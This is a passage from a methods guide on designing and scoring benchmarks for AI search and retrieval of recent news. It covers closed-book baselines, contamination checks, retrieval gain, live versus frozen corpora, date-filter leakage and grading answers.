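Suppose a test has 200 questions, of which six have wrong reference answers and eight have a second valid answer. Then w is 3%, u is 4%, and a perfect system's expected score is 1 − 0.03 − 0.02 = 95%. A system that scores 94% may have almost no room for improvement.

Wrong reference answers can also make a test rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose ten of the 200 reference answers are wrong because they came from early news reports. System A checks official records. It correctly answers 171 of the 190 questions with correct reference answers but gets no points for the other ten, so it scores 85.5%. System B uses the first report it finds. It correctly answers only 167 of the 190 but repeats the error in eight of the other ten, so it scores 175 points, or 87.5%, and ranks above System A despite being less accurate.

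High scores can help show how many reference answers are wrong. OpenAI's own search service, running GPT-5.2, scored 90.0% on LiveNewsBench's 200 approved questions, so at most 20 reference answers can be wrong, unless the service made the same mistakes as the question writer. EvoBrowseComp's scores are too low to set a useful limit. In the worst case, every question that failed human review (12.2% of the sample) has a wrong reference answer, and a perfect system could score at most 87.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% in English in June 2026, which would then mean it had answered about 53% of the sound questions correctly.

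## Testing what models can answer without retrieval

A clearly worded question with a correct reference answer is still useless for measuring retrieval if the model can answer it with search switched off. The closed-book test detects such questions directly and is more dependable than asking people which questions are fresh. Li and colleagues gave four reviewers 60 OKBench questions each, and the reviewers each marked between 4 and 26 as outdated. They had mostly different questions, but they also tended to disagree about the ones they shared.

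A low closed-book score doesn't show that the answers are new, because a model would also fail on obscure facts from decades ago. The builder therefore still needs the date window. The score also applies only to the model tested, so the builder has to repeat the closed-book test for every model evaluated.

### Running the test

The closed-book run should differ from the main run only in that the model has no search or documents. The model should get the same question, current date and reasoning settings, and the same grader should mark its answers. The builder should also switch off any other tool that can reach the web, such as code execution. *LiveBrowseComp* ran DeepSeek V4 closed-book without reasoning but let the Kimi and GLM models reason, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

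The test must also make the model answer when it is unsure, because some models guess more readily than others. Suppose two models could each guess 20 of 100 answers correctly, but the first answers every question and the second declines 90. If refusals count as wrong, the first scores 20% and the second about 2%. The builder might wrongly conclude that the second model can't answer the questions without retrieval, when it could guess as many as the first and use those guesses to decide what to search for.

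The LiveNewsBench scores may understate what the models know in this way. Zhang and colleagues' grader can mark answers correct, incorrect or not attempted, but they report only the share marked correct. They publish the instructions for the search agent but not for the closed-book run, so it is unclear how firmly they required an answer.

Refusals probably lowered the human scores on OKBench too. Before reading the articles, Li and colleagues' reviewers answered only 10 of 100 questions correctly, while random guessing among the four options would have gotten about 25 right. The reviewers could also choose "I do not know". Li and colleagues take the low score as proof that prior knowledge isn't enough, but the reviewers would probably have done much better if they had been required to choose an answer.

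LiveBrowseComp's closed-book instructions are a better example to follow. They tell the model to compare each clue with what it knows, make its best guess when uncertain and always give a final answer.

Models choose their words partly at random, so a single attempt can miss an answer that the model would give on another. LiveBrowseComp allows four attempts. The builder can then report the average accuracy per attempt or the share of questions the model answers correctly at least once, which researchers call pass@4. If a model has the same chance p of answering each question on every attempt, then

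pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

MiniMax M2.5 had a pass@4 of 44.5% on BrowseComp, meaning it answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. If the attempts were independent, its accuracy per attempt must be between about 14% and 44.5%. It would be 14% if the model were equally likely to answer every question correctly, and 44.5% if it answered the same questions correctly every time.

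Pass@4 helps find questions that a model may be able to answer, but average accuracy across attempts is the right baseline if the main test allows one attempt. Pass@4 is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions because a model guessing at random among four options would get about 68% of them right at least once in four attempts.

### Closed-book scores compared

The table includes SealQA-Hard, a set of fixed questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Zhang and colleagues ran it alongside FreshQA and LiveNewsBench.

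| Test set | Models tested | Closed-book scores |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Leading models of late 2025 | 55.3 to 74.3% |
| SealQA-Hard | The same models | 21.3 to 46.5% |
| LiveNewsBench | The same models and two weaker ones | 3.5 to 21.5% |
| OKBench, four options | Models of 2024 and early 2025 | 26.6 to 60.0% |
| OKBench, short answers | Mostly the same models | 2.7 to 17.8% |
| EvoBrowseComp, English | Models available in June 2026 | 0.0 to 9.0% |
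| EvoBrowseComp, Chinese | The same models | 1.2 to 14.0% |
| LiveBrowseComp | Models of spring 2026 | Below 2% |

FreshQA and LiveNewsBench give the most informative comparison, because the same models were tested on both. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 74.3% on FreshQA and 20.5% on LiveNewsBench. Even on the FreshQA questions whose answers change fastest, the models scored 34 to 47%. Zhang and colleagues explain that many of these answers change slowly and predictably, so an old answer may still be right. The other rows differ in models, question formats and numbers of attempts, so small differences between their scores mean little.

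Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest closed-book score on both the English and Chinese halves of EvoBrowseComp. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Wang and colleagues used to write the questions, came second on both. It scored 6.3% in English and 10.3% in Chinese, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.8% and 3.5%. A model may be better at predicting the answers to questions it wrote, although DeepSeek-V3.2 may simply guess more readily. A builder who plans to test the model that wrote the questions should look at its closed-book score separately.

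Comparing closed-book scores across model sizes can also show whether background knowledge helps models answer the questions. Larger models have more background knowledge, so a steep rise in accuracy with size suggests that they are working out answers from that knowledge or from the answer options. On OKBench's multiple-choice questions, closed-book accuracy rose from 28.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 56.3% for the largest. On the English half of EvoBrowseComp, four Qwen3.5 models of very different sizes all scored between 0.8% and 2.9%.

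### Correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing

A standard formula estimates how many multiple-choice answers a model knows. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among m options for the rest. Its expected score s is k + (1 − k)/m, which gives

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.2% closed-book on OKBench's four-option questions. Correcting for guessing gives (0.572 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 43%. But when Li and colleagues removed the options, the model answered only 16.1% of the questions correctly.

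The formula fails here because it assumes that a model without the answer picks at random, but a large model can often rule out implausible options. The assumption is more realistic for a very weak model such as Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 26.6% with options. For that model, the formula gives 2.1%, close to its short-answer score of 2.8%.

The corrected figure is therefore best read as the score the model gained from its knowledge and the options together. Running the questions without options measures what the model could answer unaided more reliably than any correction does.

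### Memory, inference and luck

A correct closed-book answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. For example, LiveNewsBench includes a question about which US agency attacked a Venezuelan dock. A model that answers "the CIA" may have read about the strike in training, inferred the answer from the agency's history, or guessed correctly from a handful of candidates. If the model remembers the strike, the builder set the date window wrongly, but if it inferred the answer, the question is too predictable even though the window may be right.

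A model trained before the events can help separate memory from inference. The training data for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b end in June 2024, but the model scored 10.0% closed-book on LiveNewsBench, whose test questions are about events in late 2025. It can't have remembered those events, so it must have inferred the answers, guessed them, or known them because they were older facts. GPT-5.2 scored 21.5%, and its extra points could come from better inference or more recent training data.

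The builder can also change the question. If a model still answers "the CIA" when asked about an invented strike on a dock in another country, it is probably relying on the agency's reputation. A model that correctly gives a detail background knowledge can't supply, such as the exact day of the real strike, has probably read about the event. Repeating a question helps identify lucky guesses, since a random guess tends to change from one attempt to the next.

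Inference can help a model considerably when it has to judge whether a claim is true. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 280 claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff. Forty were true, and 240 were falsehoods written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini answered as a series of simulated American adults, rating how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 without seeing any articles.

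The model rated the true claims 0.77 points higher on average than the false ones. When Guo and colleagues counted only false claims for which the model reported some knowledge of the topic, the gap was 1.27 points. It was 0.28 points for false claims where the model reported no factual basis. General knowledge of a topic apparently helped the model reject false claims about events that were not in its training data.

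The wording of the claims also helped the model. Guo and colleagues described to it the persuasion tactics that often appear in misinformation and reminded it that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. The gap grew to 2.06 points, although the description contained no facts about the events. A builder who has a language model write false claims should therefore expect other models to detect some of them from their style, a problem that short-answer questions avoid.

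### Hiding the names in a claim

In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tried to detect when a model judges claims from memory. They used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers have judged, and asked the model Qwen3-14B to label each claim true or false without any evidence. They then replaced the names of people, places and organisations, along with details such as dates, with placeholders and asked again. The model's answer should stay much the same if it judges a claim from its content, but may change if it needed those details to recall the outcome.

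Overall accuracy on the 2,554 claims containing such details fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%. But this small change concealed two large ones.

| Claims | Number | Judged correctly with names | Judged correctly without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 819 | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False | 1,735 | 84.6% | 93.7% |

With the names hidden, the model called nearly everything false. For example, it had been certain that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, but it rejected the same claim about an unnamed rapper. It judged about 240 fewer true claims correctly and about 160 more false ones. Always answering "false" would have scored 67.9%. A builder who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the model's shift toward answering "false".

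Masking also makes a claim harder to judge, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training data end in 2017, before almost all the claims. Masking the names raised the share of true claims it recognised from 39.4% to 68.6%. In phi-4, a second modern model, the share fell from 27.7% to 3.9%, similar to the drop in Qwen3-14B. Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of the drop in Qwen3-14B comes from losing access to remembered outcomes.

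That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the experiment supports. GPT-2-XL is a poor comparison because it classified only 60.6% of the original claims correctly, fewer than it would have by always answering "false". Masking a name also removes background information about the person. A model might label the claim that Kanye West was running for president as true because its training data describes him as famous and outspoken. The masking software also garbled some claims. For example, it labelled COVID-19 as a person, which turned a claim about a Russian vaccine into one about a vaccine to fight somebody.

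Masking can't be applied directly to most short-answer questions, since nobody could say which firm is rebuilding the pier in an unnamed town. It can still expose a predictable question. If the builder replaces "Venezuelan" with "a foreign country's" and a model still answers "the CIA", the rest of the wording is enough to suggest the answer.

### New claims about old facts

A model can also answer from memory when the claim is new but the underlying fact is old. Suppose a Halvern councillor says in November 2026 that Osterlund Marine built the town's original pier in 1987. The claim and any article checking it would fall after the model's training cutoff, but the model could confirm it from an old history of the town in its training data.

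*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (July 2026) found this problem in ClaimReview2025Q4, a set of claims published in the last quarter of 2025. The researchers had six models write a fact-checking article about each claim, then compared the results with the published articles using three measures of similarity. They treated a close match as a sign that the model already had the relevant information. By this test, between 17% and 29% of the claims made after the cutoff were potentially contaminated.

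The four case-study claims exceeded the threshold on every measure for all six models. They concerned facts, such as historical events and established policies, that the models could have learned before their cutoffs. A close match doesn't prove memory, since a model could also infer what a fact-checker would write. But the case studies are another reason to date a question by when its answer first became public rather than by the date of the article or claim that prompted it.

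*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* reports that contamination raised macro-F1 by up to 11.34 points and distorted the ranking of systems. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives each possible verdict equal weight.

### Measuring what retrieval adds

The simplest measure of how much retrieval helps is the gain, which is the score with search minus the closed-book score. The table shows the gain for four models that Zhang and colleagues tested on LiveNewsBench around the end of 2025. The last column divides the gain by the share of questions the model couldn't answer closed-book.

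| Model | Closed-book | With search | Gain in points | Gain as a share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | 74.5 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 72.5% | 58.5 | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 52.5 | 67% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 34.0 | 40% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-4.1 with search, but search improved its score by six points less because it already answered more questions correctly without it. The last column divides each model's gain by the share of questions it missed without search, which is (s − c)/(1 − c), where c is the closed-book score and s is the score with search. The two models are nearly equal on this measure.

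Neither measure shows why a system gained little. Kimi K2 Thinking failed to request searches or pages in the required format on 44% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking. Its low gain therefore reflects its ability to follow the format as much as its ability to find information. The builder should count format errors separately, since a different search tool might avoid them.

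Both measures also hide answers that the model loses by searching. Suppose a system takes 200 questions with these results:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong closed-book | 110 | 50 |

Search raises the score from 20% to 70%. The system gains 110 correct answers and loses 10 that it got right without search. Readers can see both effects if the builder publishes all four numbers.

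### Searching when the evidence is missing

LiveBrowseComp's experiment with missing documents shows how large the losses can be on old questions. It used a frozen corpus from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that labels whether each document supports the answer. LiveBrowseComp removed the supporting documents, leaving only irrelevant ones and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

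Average pass@4 fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with search. Some models lost more. With search, MiniMax M2.5 scored only 8.0%, down from 44.5%, while Kimi-K2.6 scored 2.3%, down from 25.5%. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. This conclusion is supported by another result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds in only 25 to 32% of cases.

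The instructions may explain part of the fall, however. The closed-book instructions were to make a best guess, while the default search instructions were to avoid unsupported speculation and answer after collecting enough information. A model that could have guessed correctly but found no supporting evidence might therefore not answer under the search instructions. That might be better for a real user, but it would count as wrong in this experiment.

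Hard negatives could also have misled the models more than an ordinary failed search would. A fairer test would ask for a best guess in both conditions and include a run with only irrelevant documents. It could also record each model's guess before the first search, to show whether searching led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Recent or merely obscure?

Models can correctly answer almost none of LiveBrowseComp's questions without search. Even with search, the eleven models averaged 28 to 43% on LiveBrowseComp over four attempts, compared with 51 to 77% on BrowseComp. The researchers argue that BrowseComp had rewarded models for what they already knew.

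People solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of LiveBrowseComp questions, and took similar amounts of time, which is good evidence that the new questions aren't harder in general. The models' behaviour also fits the explanation. They finished many BrowseComp questions after very few steps, as if checking a guess made before searching, but they finished few LiveBrowseComp questions that quickly.

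The LiveBrowseComp events are obscure as well as recent, and people's results can't separate the two effects, because a person may know as little about an obscure film from 2016 as about one from 2026. The same may be true of a model, so the low closed-book scores could be due in large part to obscurity. The search service that the models used may also cover obscure new pages less well than the search engines people used. The researchers acknowledge that relying on one service could affect their results.

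To separate the effects of recency and obscurity, a builder could write four groups of questions that people find equally difficult: old and prominent, old and obscure, new and prominent, and new and obscure. If models scored close to zero closed-book on the old, obscure questions, recency would do little to lower scores further. A large gap between scores on old and new questions that are equally obscure would support LiveBrowseComp's explanation.

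The changes in ranking are weaker evidence than they first appear, because one model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounts for most of the change. It rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp, while GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two sets, where 1 means the same order, and 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. Recalculating the first correlation from the published scores gives 0.77, and leaving out DeepSeek V3.2 raises it to 0.92.

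The models with the most closed-book knowledge didn't always drop the most, either. MiniMax M2.5, with a closed-book pass@4 of 44.5%, dropped 32 points between the two sets. GLM 5.1 had a pass@4 of 23.3% but dropped 34 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 22.5% and dropped 23. Memory probably inflated the BrowseComp scores, but it doesn't explain very well why some models dropped more than others.

### Dropping questions that models can answer

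The builder can drop every question that a model answers without retrieval, but screening with only one of the tested models puts that model at a disadvantage.

Suppose models A and B can each answer 60 of 500 questions without retrieval, including 20 that both can answer, and each finds 70% of the other answers by searching. Both score 73.6%. If the test's builder drops the 60 questions A can answer without retrieval, 440 remain. A now has to search for every answer and scores 70.0%, but B can still answer 40 of them without searching and scores 72.7%. If the builder instead drops all 100 questions that at least one model can answer without retrieval, both score 70.0%.

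The fairer rule is therefore to drop any question that at least one tested model can reliably answer without retrieval. Screening costs more as the number of models grows, and a model released later would still have an advantage because the builder hadn't screened the questions against it. For EvoBrowseComp's yearly update, Wang and colleagues plan to remove only questions that most of the leading models answer without tools. This keeps more questions, but some of them can still be answered by one or two models without tools.

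Removing questions that models can answer without retrieval also changes what the test rewards. Models tend to guess expected outcomes, so the remaining questions have more surprising answers. If the builder removes every question where the obvious agency was responsible for an attack, the obvious agency will usually be the wrong answer to the remaining questions about attacks. A system that rejects its first guess could then score well without searching better.

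It is often possible to repair a question instead. The pattern of correct answers suggests what went wrong.

| Correct closed-book answers | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new models, on most attempts | The wording or background knowledge suggests the answer | Reword the question or ask for a less predictable detail |
| Only models with later cutoffs, on most attempts | The answer was in their training data | Check when the answer first became public |
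| Mainly the model that wrote the question | The question reflects the writer's habits | Have another model or a person rewrite it |
| One model, on one attempt in several | Luck | Keep the question |

After any repairs, the builder should rerun the closed-book test and publish the new scores. Models will still answer a few questions correctly, but this does little harm if readers can see each model's count.

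### Inventing the events

The only way to completely rule out a model's memory of an event is to invent the event. Max Glockner and colleagues did this in 2025 for the test set NeoQA. They used a language model to generate timelines of invented events involving invented people and organisations, along with news articles and questions about them. No model could have read about these events before the test set existed.

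With invented news, the builder also controls all the evidence. For the invented Halvern pier, the builder could write one article naming Osterlund Marine and another reporting an earlier repair by a different firm. Leaving out the first article would then make the question unanswerable.

Questions about invented events also need a closed-book test, because models can still infer or guess the answers. If the generated stories follow familiar patterns, such as the largest firm always winning the contract, a model may predict the outcome. Once the builder publishes the articles, they can also end up in the training data of later models.

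The main drawback is that the system searches a frozen corpus, which the builder has to supply, instead of the real web. Generated articles may lack the paywalls, copied stories and partly corrected errors that make real news hard to search. Publishing them on the live web would restore some of that difficulty but also spread false news.

Invented events are therefore best for testing how well a system reads, combines sources and recognises when evidence is missing. Real events are still needed to test whether it can find current information on the web. A builder with the resources to make both sets could compare a system's results on them. A system that does well on the invented news but badly on the real news probably has more trouble finding the right pages than understanding them.

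## Running the test and grading the answers

When the questions are about real events, the tested system can search the live web, as in LiveNewsBench, or a stored collection of articles, as in OKBench. For invented events, the builder has to supply a fixed collection of documents.

### The live web or a frozen corpus

When people use a retrieval-augmented system, it searches the live web. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026) compares two agents that look for datasets. It took its queries from an older test but had the agents search Google's live indexes rather than the documents supplied with those queries, so they had to cope with messy pages and could find newly published data. A frozen corpus can also include new material if the builder collects it just before the test, but it will be far smaller and tidier than the web.

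Nobody can exactly repeat a test run on the live web, because pages change or disappear. A changed page can also make the reference answer wrong, which *TimeWarp* (2026) gives as a reason for not testing web agents on live sites. It adds that bot defences such as CAPTCHAs interfere with automated tests and will probably become stricter. If a website blocks one system's tools but not another's, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to search skill.

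A frozen corpus makes results much easier to repeat because every system searches the same documents whenever it runs. For example, Li and colleagues published two sets of OKBench figures for one model given the top three articles from each of three retrievers. The two figures for each retriever differ by less than one point.

Building a frozen corpus for multi-hop questions takes more work. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one in *BrowseComp-Plus* for BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions come with answers but no source pages. OpenAI's o3 model searched the web for pages to support each clue, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking them. To make the search harder, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the researchers added up to 100 Google results for each query. The corpus has about 100,000 documents and covers 830 of the questions.

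Chen and colleagues describe several causes for the 436 lost questions. For 124 questions, o3 gave no usable evidence. For another 137, the software couldn't download at least one cited page, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. The other 175 failed the human check, mostly because the students couldn't find enough evidence. *UniACE* (2026), which extended this corpus, attributes the losses only to expired links and changed pages. Nobody knows how many of the 436 had really become unanswerable. The builder of a recent-events test can avoid most of these losses by saving the source pages while writing the questions.

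### Searching one, five and ten days of news

A frozen corpus also allows a fair comparison of retrievers. BM25 ranks articles by the words they share with the question, and a rare word such as "Halvern" counts for much more than a common one such as "October". Each repetition of a word adds less to an article's score, and the formula adjusts for length so that long articles don't rank higher just because they contain more words.

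Dense retrievers such as DPR compare lists of numbers instead. Their neural networks are trained to give similar lists to texts about the same thing, so an article about a "jetty" can match a question about a "pier". DPR uses one list for a whole passage, while ColBERT v2 uses one for each token and matches every token in the question with the most similar token in the article.

Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer OKBench's multiple-choice questions from 22 March 2025 using articles from each retriever. They repeated the test with news from the previous one, five and ten days. The table shows the model's accuracy with the top article alone and with the top ten.

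| Retriever | Top article, 1 day | 5 days | 10 days | Top ten articles, 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 90.5% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 92.6% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| ColBERT v2 | 80.1% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 89.3% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| DPR | 66.3% | 59.5% | 57.5% | 84.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |

Extending the search back from one day of news to ten lowered DPR's score by about nine points but BM25's by only about two. The number of articles the model read mattered even more. With one day of news, BM25 led DPR by 24 points when the model read one article but by only 8 when it read ten. A builder who published only one of these figures would mislead readers about how much the retrievers differ.

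The retrievers found the source article much less often than the model answered correctly. On one day of news, BM25 ranked the source first for 58.7% of questions, yet the model answered 90.5% correctly. If every other article had been useless, the model would have scored about 95% on the questions where it had the source, as in the oracle condition, and about 31% on the rest, as in the closed-book condition, for a total of roughly 68%. The other 22 points probably came from different articles about the same story. The comparison is approximate because the published rates for finding the source appear to cover only a fifth of the 2,350 questions, since they are all multiples of 1/470.

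BM25 may have an unfair advantage on OKBench. GPT-4.1 wrote each question from the article itself, with instructions to use explicit names and dates and to copy the answer word for word. The questions therefore share many rare words with their sources. Someone who hasn't read the article might instead search for "Halvern jetty repairs" when the newspaper wrote "pier reconstruction". Li and colleagues also cite the names in news stories as a reason BM25 does well, and note that DPR and ColBERT v2 were trained on other kinds of text.

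On BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions describe things without naming them, dense retrieval beat BM25 instead. Chen and colleagues found in August 2025 that GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer dense retriever. GPT-4.1's score rose from 14.6% to 35.4% with the same change. The wording of the questions and the better retriever could both have contributed. To check whether the wording of a test set favors BM25, a builder can have someone who hasn't seen the articles rewrite 200 questions in different words where possible, then see whether BM25's lead shrinks.

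### Limits on searching

On the live web, the test builder controls the search mainly by setting limits. LiveNewsBench's standard limit is five searches and five page visits, and each query counts separately even when an agent sends several at once. An agent that exceeds either limit fails the question immediately. The table shows the results for six models, from around the end of 2025 or earlier, when Zhang and colleagues changed only the search limit.

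| Model | 1 search | 3 searches | 5 searches | 7 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 48.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.5% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.5% | 70.0% | 60.5% | 74.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.5% | 47.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |

Most of the improvement came between one search and three. The gains from a higher limit are consistent only when comparing the first and last columns, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as consistent without that qualification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 15 points when the limit rose from five to seven, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost 10 between three and five. A higher limit shouldn't hurt in itself, because an agent can stop early. The paper doesn't discuss these drops, which might be due to different search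 results on different days or a technical fault in one run.

The results for one search partly measure how well a model follows instructions. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7.5% with one search, below its 14.0% with no search. It often broke the output format under the one-search limit, and so lost questions it might have answered from memory. Having the software block further searches and prompt the model for an answer would distort the results less.

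### The same model in two systems

Zhang and colleagues also tested two models through their developers' own search products, which use the developer's choice of search engine, instructions and limits.

| Model | Common framework | Developer's search product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 40.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by 8 points in the common framework but trailed by 50 in the developers' products. The researchers couldn't see enough of either product to explain the changes. Each score measures a model together with its search engine, instructions and limits, so neither column isolates the models' own search ability.

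*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) distinguishes claims about models from claims about products. To compare models, the builder runs them all in the same reference agent. To compare products, the builder tests each complete system as its developer supplies it. Someone choosing a search product needs the product scores, while someone choosing a model to build into their own software needs the model scores. The paper also recommends repeating a test under conditions declared in advance, such as the live web and several dated snapshots, to see whether a result holds.

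Other people can interpret a score only if they know the settings. The examples in the table show how much some of them matter.

| Setting to publish | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | With one search allowed on LiveNewsBench, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 48.5% with reasoning and 20.0% without. |
| Retriever or search engine | GPT-5 gained 14 points on BrowseComp-Plus with a different retriever. |
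| Number of results | Llama 3.1 8B gained 18 points on OKBench when DPR supplied ten articles instead of one. |
| Amount of text from each result | The BrowseComp-Plus search tool cut documents to 512 tokens, which left out the answer for 13.5% of questions. |
| Search limits and penalties | Kimi K2 Thinking did worse with one search than with none. |

The builder should also publish the date of every run, the grader's instructions, and the full instructions given to the model, including any current date. If the system searches the live web, it helps to save each query and everything the tools returned so that other researchers can recheck the old answers. They still can't run a new system under the same conditions.

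### Why a date filter can't restore the old web

Suppose a new model comes out in March 2027 and the builder wants to compare it with systems tested on 1 December 2026. Google's "before:" filter limits results to pages from before a chosen date. It seems the builder could set this to 1 December and rerun the old test.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' date filters for retrospective forecasting, in which a system predicts a known outcome using only information from before a cutoff. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each through Google's filter, with the cutoff set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. The model gpt-oss-120b then rated how much each page revealed about the answer, from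 0 for nothing useful to 4 for the answer itself.

About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the cutoff. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The ratings matched those of human annotators for 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

Later information got past the filters in four ways:

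- **Updated pages.** A database of North Korean missile launches first appeared in 2017, but its editors had added launches up to 2023.
- **Related articles.** A page from 2016 carried a link to a story about a launch in December 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.
- **Wrong dates.** A page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

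These leaks greatly improved the forecasts. El Lahib and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without any documents and 0.242 with pages that contained no later information. With pages that strongly suggested or revealed the answer, it scored 0.108. The researchers chose these 93 questions because each had at least one revealing page, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

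This problem only partly applies to tests about past events. A forecaster must not see the outcome, but a system asked about October's pier contract is supposed to find the winner, so a page that names Osterlund Marine is not a leak. However, a web search run in March 2027 can return different results from one run earlier, even with the filter on.

Some answers may have changed. If the council replaced Osterlund Marine in January, an updated page may name only the new firm, and a system that reads it could get the October question wrong even though the reference answer is still right. Later summaries can also make the search easier. Suppose the test asks where the contract's winner opened a boatyard in November. In December, the system had to find separate articles about the contract and the boatyard. By March, a local history page created in 2015 may cover both, and the filter may let it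 through because of its original date. The missing-events problem also applies to false premises, since a complete timeline of the pier project would make it easy to see that the council never cancelled the contract.

The new model could therefore score higher than the old ones without being better at searching, or lower if the best pages have gone. The amount of later information also grows with time. In the audit, about 46% of Google's pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. The test questions may also have leaked onto the web by the time the new model is tested.

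Extra filters reduce the problem but can distort the search. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) combined a search engine's date filter with a language model that removed pages containing later information, limited the dates in other data tools, and blocked websites likely to show the outcomes. When a second model checked 2,272 search results, it flagged 1.5% of those passed to the agent, but these affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. The first model had also removed 30% of the results that the second classified as clean, which could make a search test much harder.

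A frozen corpus is better for comparisons over several months. If the test has to use the live web, the builder should run all the systems within the same few days and rerun the older ones whenever a new one is added.

### Exact matches and model graders

The simplest way to grade an answer is to compare its text with the reference answer. For OKBench's short answers, the grader ignores capitalization and punctuation but otherwise requires the same words. It checks only the first non-blank line of the response, so a response that begins with an introductory sentence on its own line fails even if the correct answer follows.

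Exact matching takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it rejects many correct answers. The test builder can reduce this problem by storing other acceptable forms, such as "Osterlund Marine Ltd" and "Østerlund Marine". This is especially useful for names from other alphabets, such as Zelensky, which newspapers also spell Zelenskyy. But the builder can't predict every form, so most recent tests use a language model to grade answers.

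Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4.1 the question, the reference answer and the system's response, and it marks the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The instructions, which come from an earlier test called SimpleQA, allow misspelled names if the person is clearly the same. A response that expresses doubt still counts as correct if it contains the full answer and nothing that contradicts it. The table shows how these rules apply to the pier question.

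| Response | Exact match | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Osterlund Marine | Correct | Correct |
| I think it was Østerlund Marine Ltd. | Incorrect | Correct |
| Either Osterlund Marine or Bay Docks | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| I couldn't find the name of the firm. | Incorrect | Not attempted |

Numerical answers need more care because, under these rules, a response must round to the same figure as the reference answer. If the reference answer is "120k", the grader should accept 115k and 124k but not 113k. If a contract is worth 4.6 million and the builder stores "about 5 million", the grader could accept 5.4 million. The builder should store the exact figure and state in the question how precise the answer must be.

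LiveNewsBench gives no credit for partly correct answers. For example, naming one of Barack Obama's two daughters counts as incorrect when the question asks for both. LLMLagBench gives 1 point out of 2 for an answer that covers some of the reference answer. Partial credit provides more information, but it makes the average harder to interpret, since 50% could mean that half the answers were right or that all of them were half right. For short factual answers, asking for one fact at a time is simpler. If a question needs two facts, such as the firm and the price, the builder can grade them separately and report how often the system got both right.

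An answer that used to be right, such as the name of a mayor who has just resigned, needs its own label because it suggests that the system relied on memory or an old page. To detect outdated answers, the builder can store each answer with the dates between which it was correct, along with the previous answer. RT-QA computes answers during the test instead of storing them.

### How well graders agree with people

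Before using a model grader, the builder should compare its grades with a person's. The percentage of matching grades can be misleading, because two graders who mark most answers correct will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching grades and pₑ is the share expected by chance.

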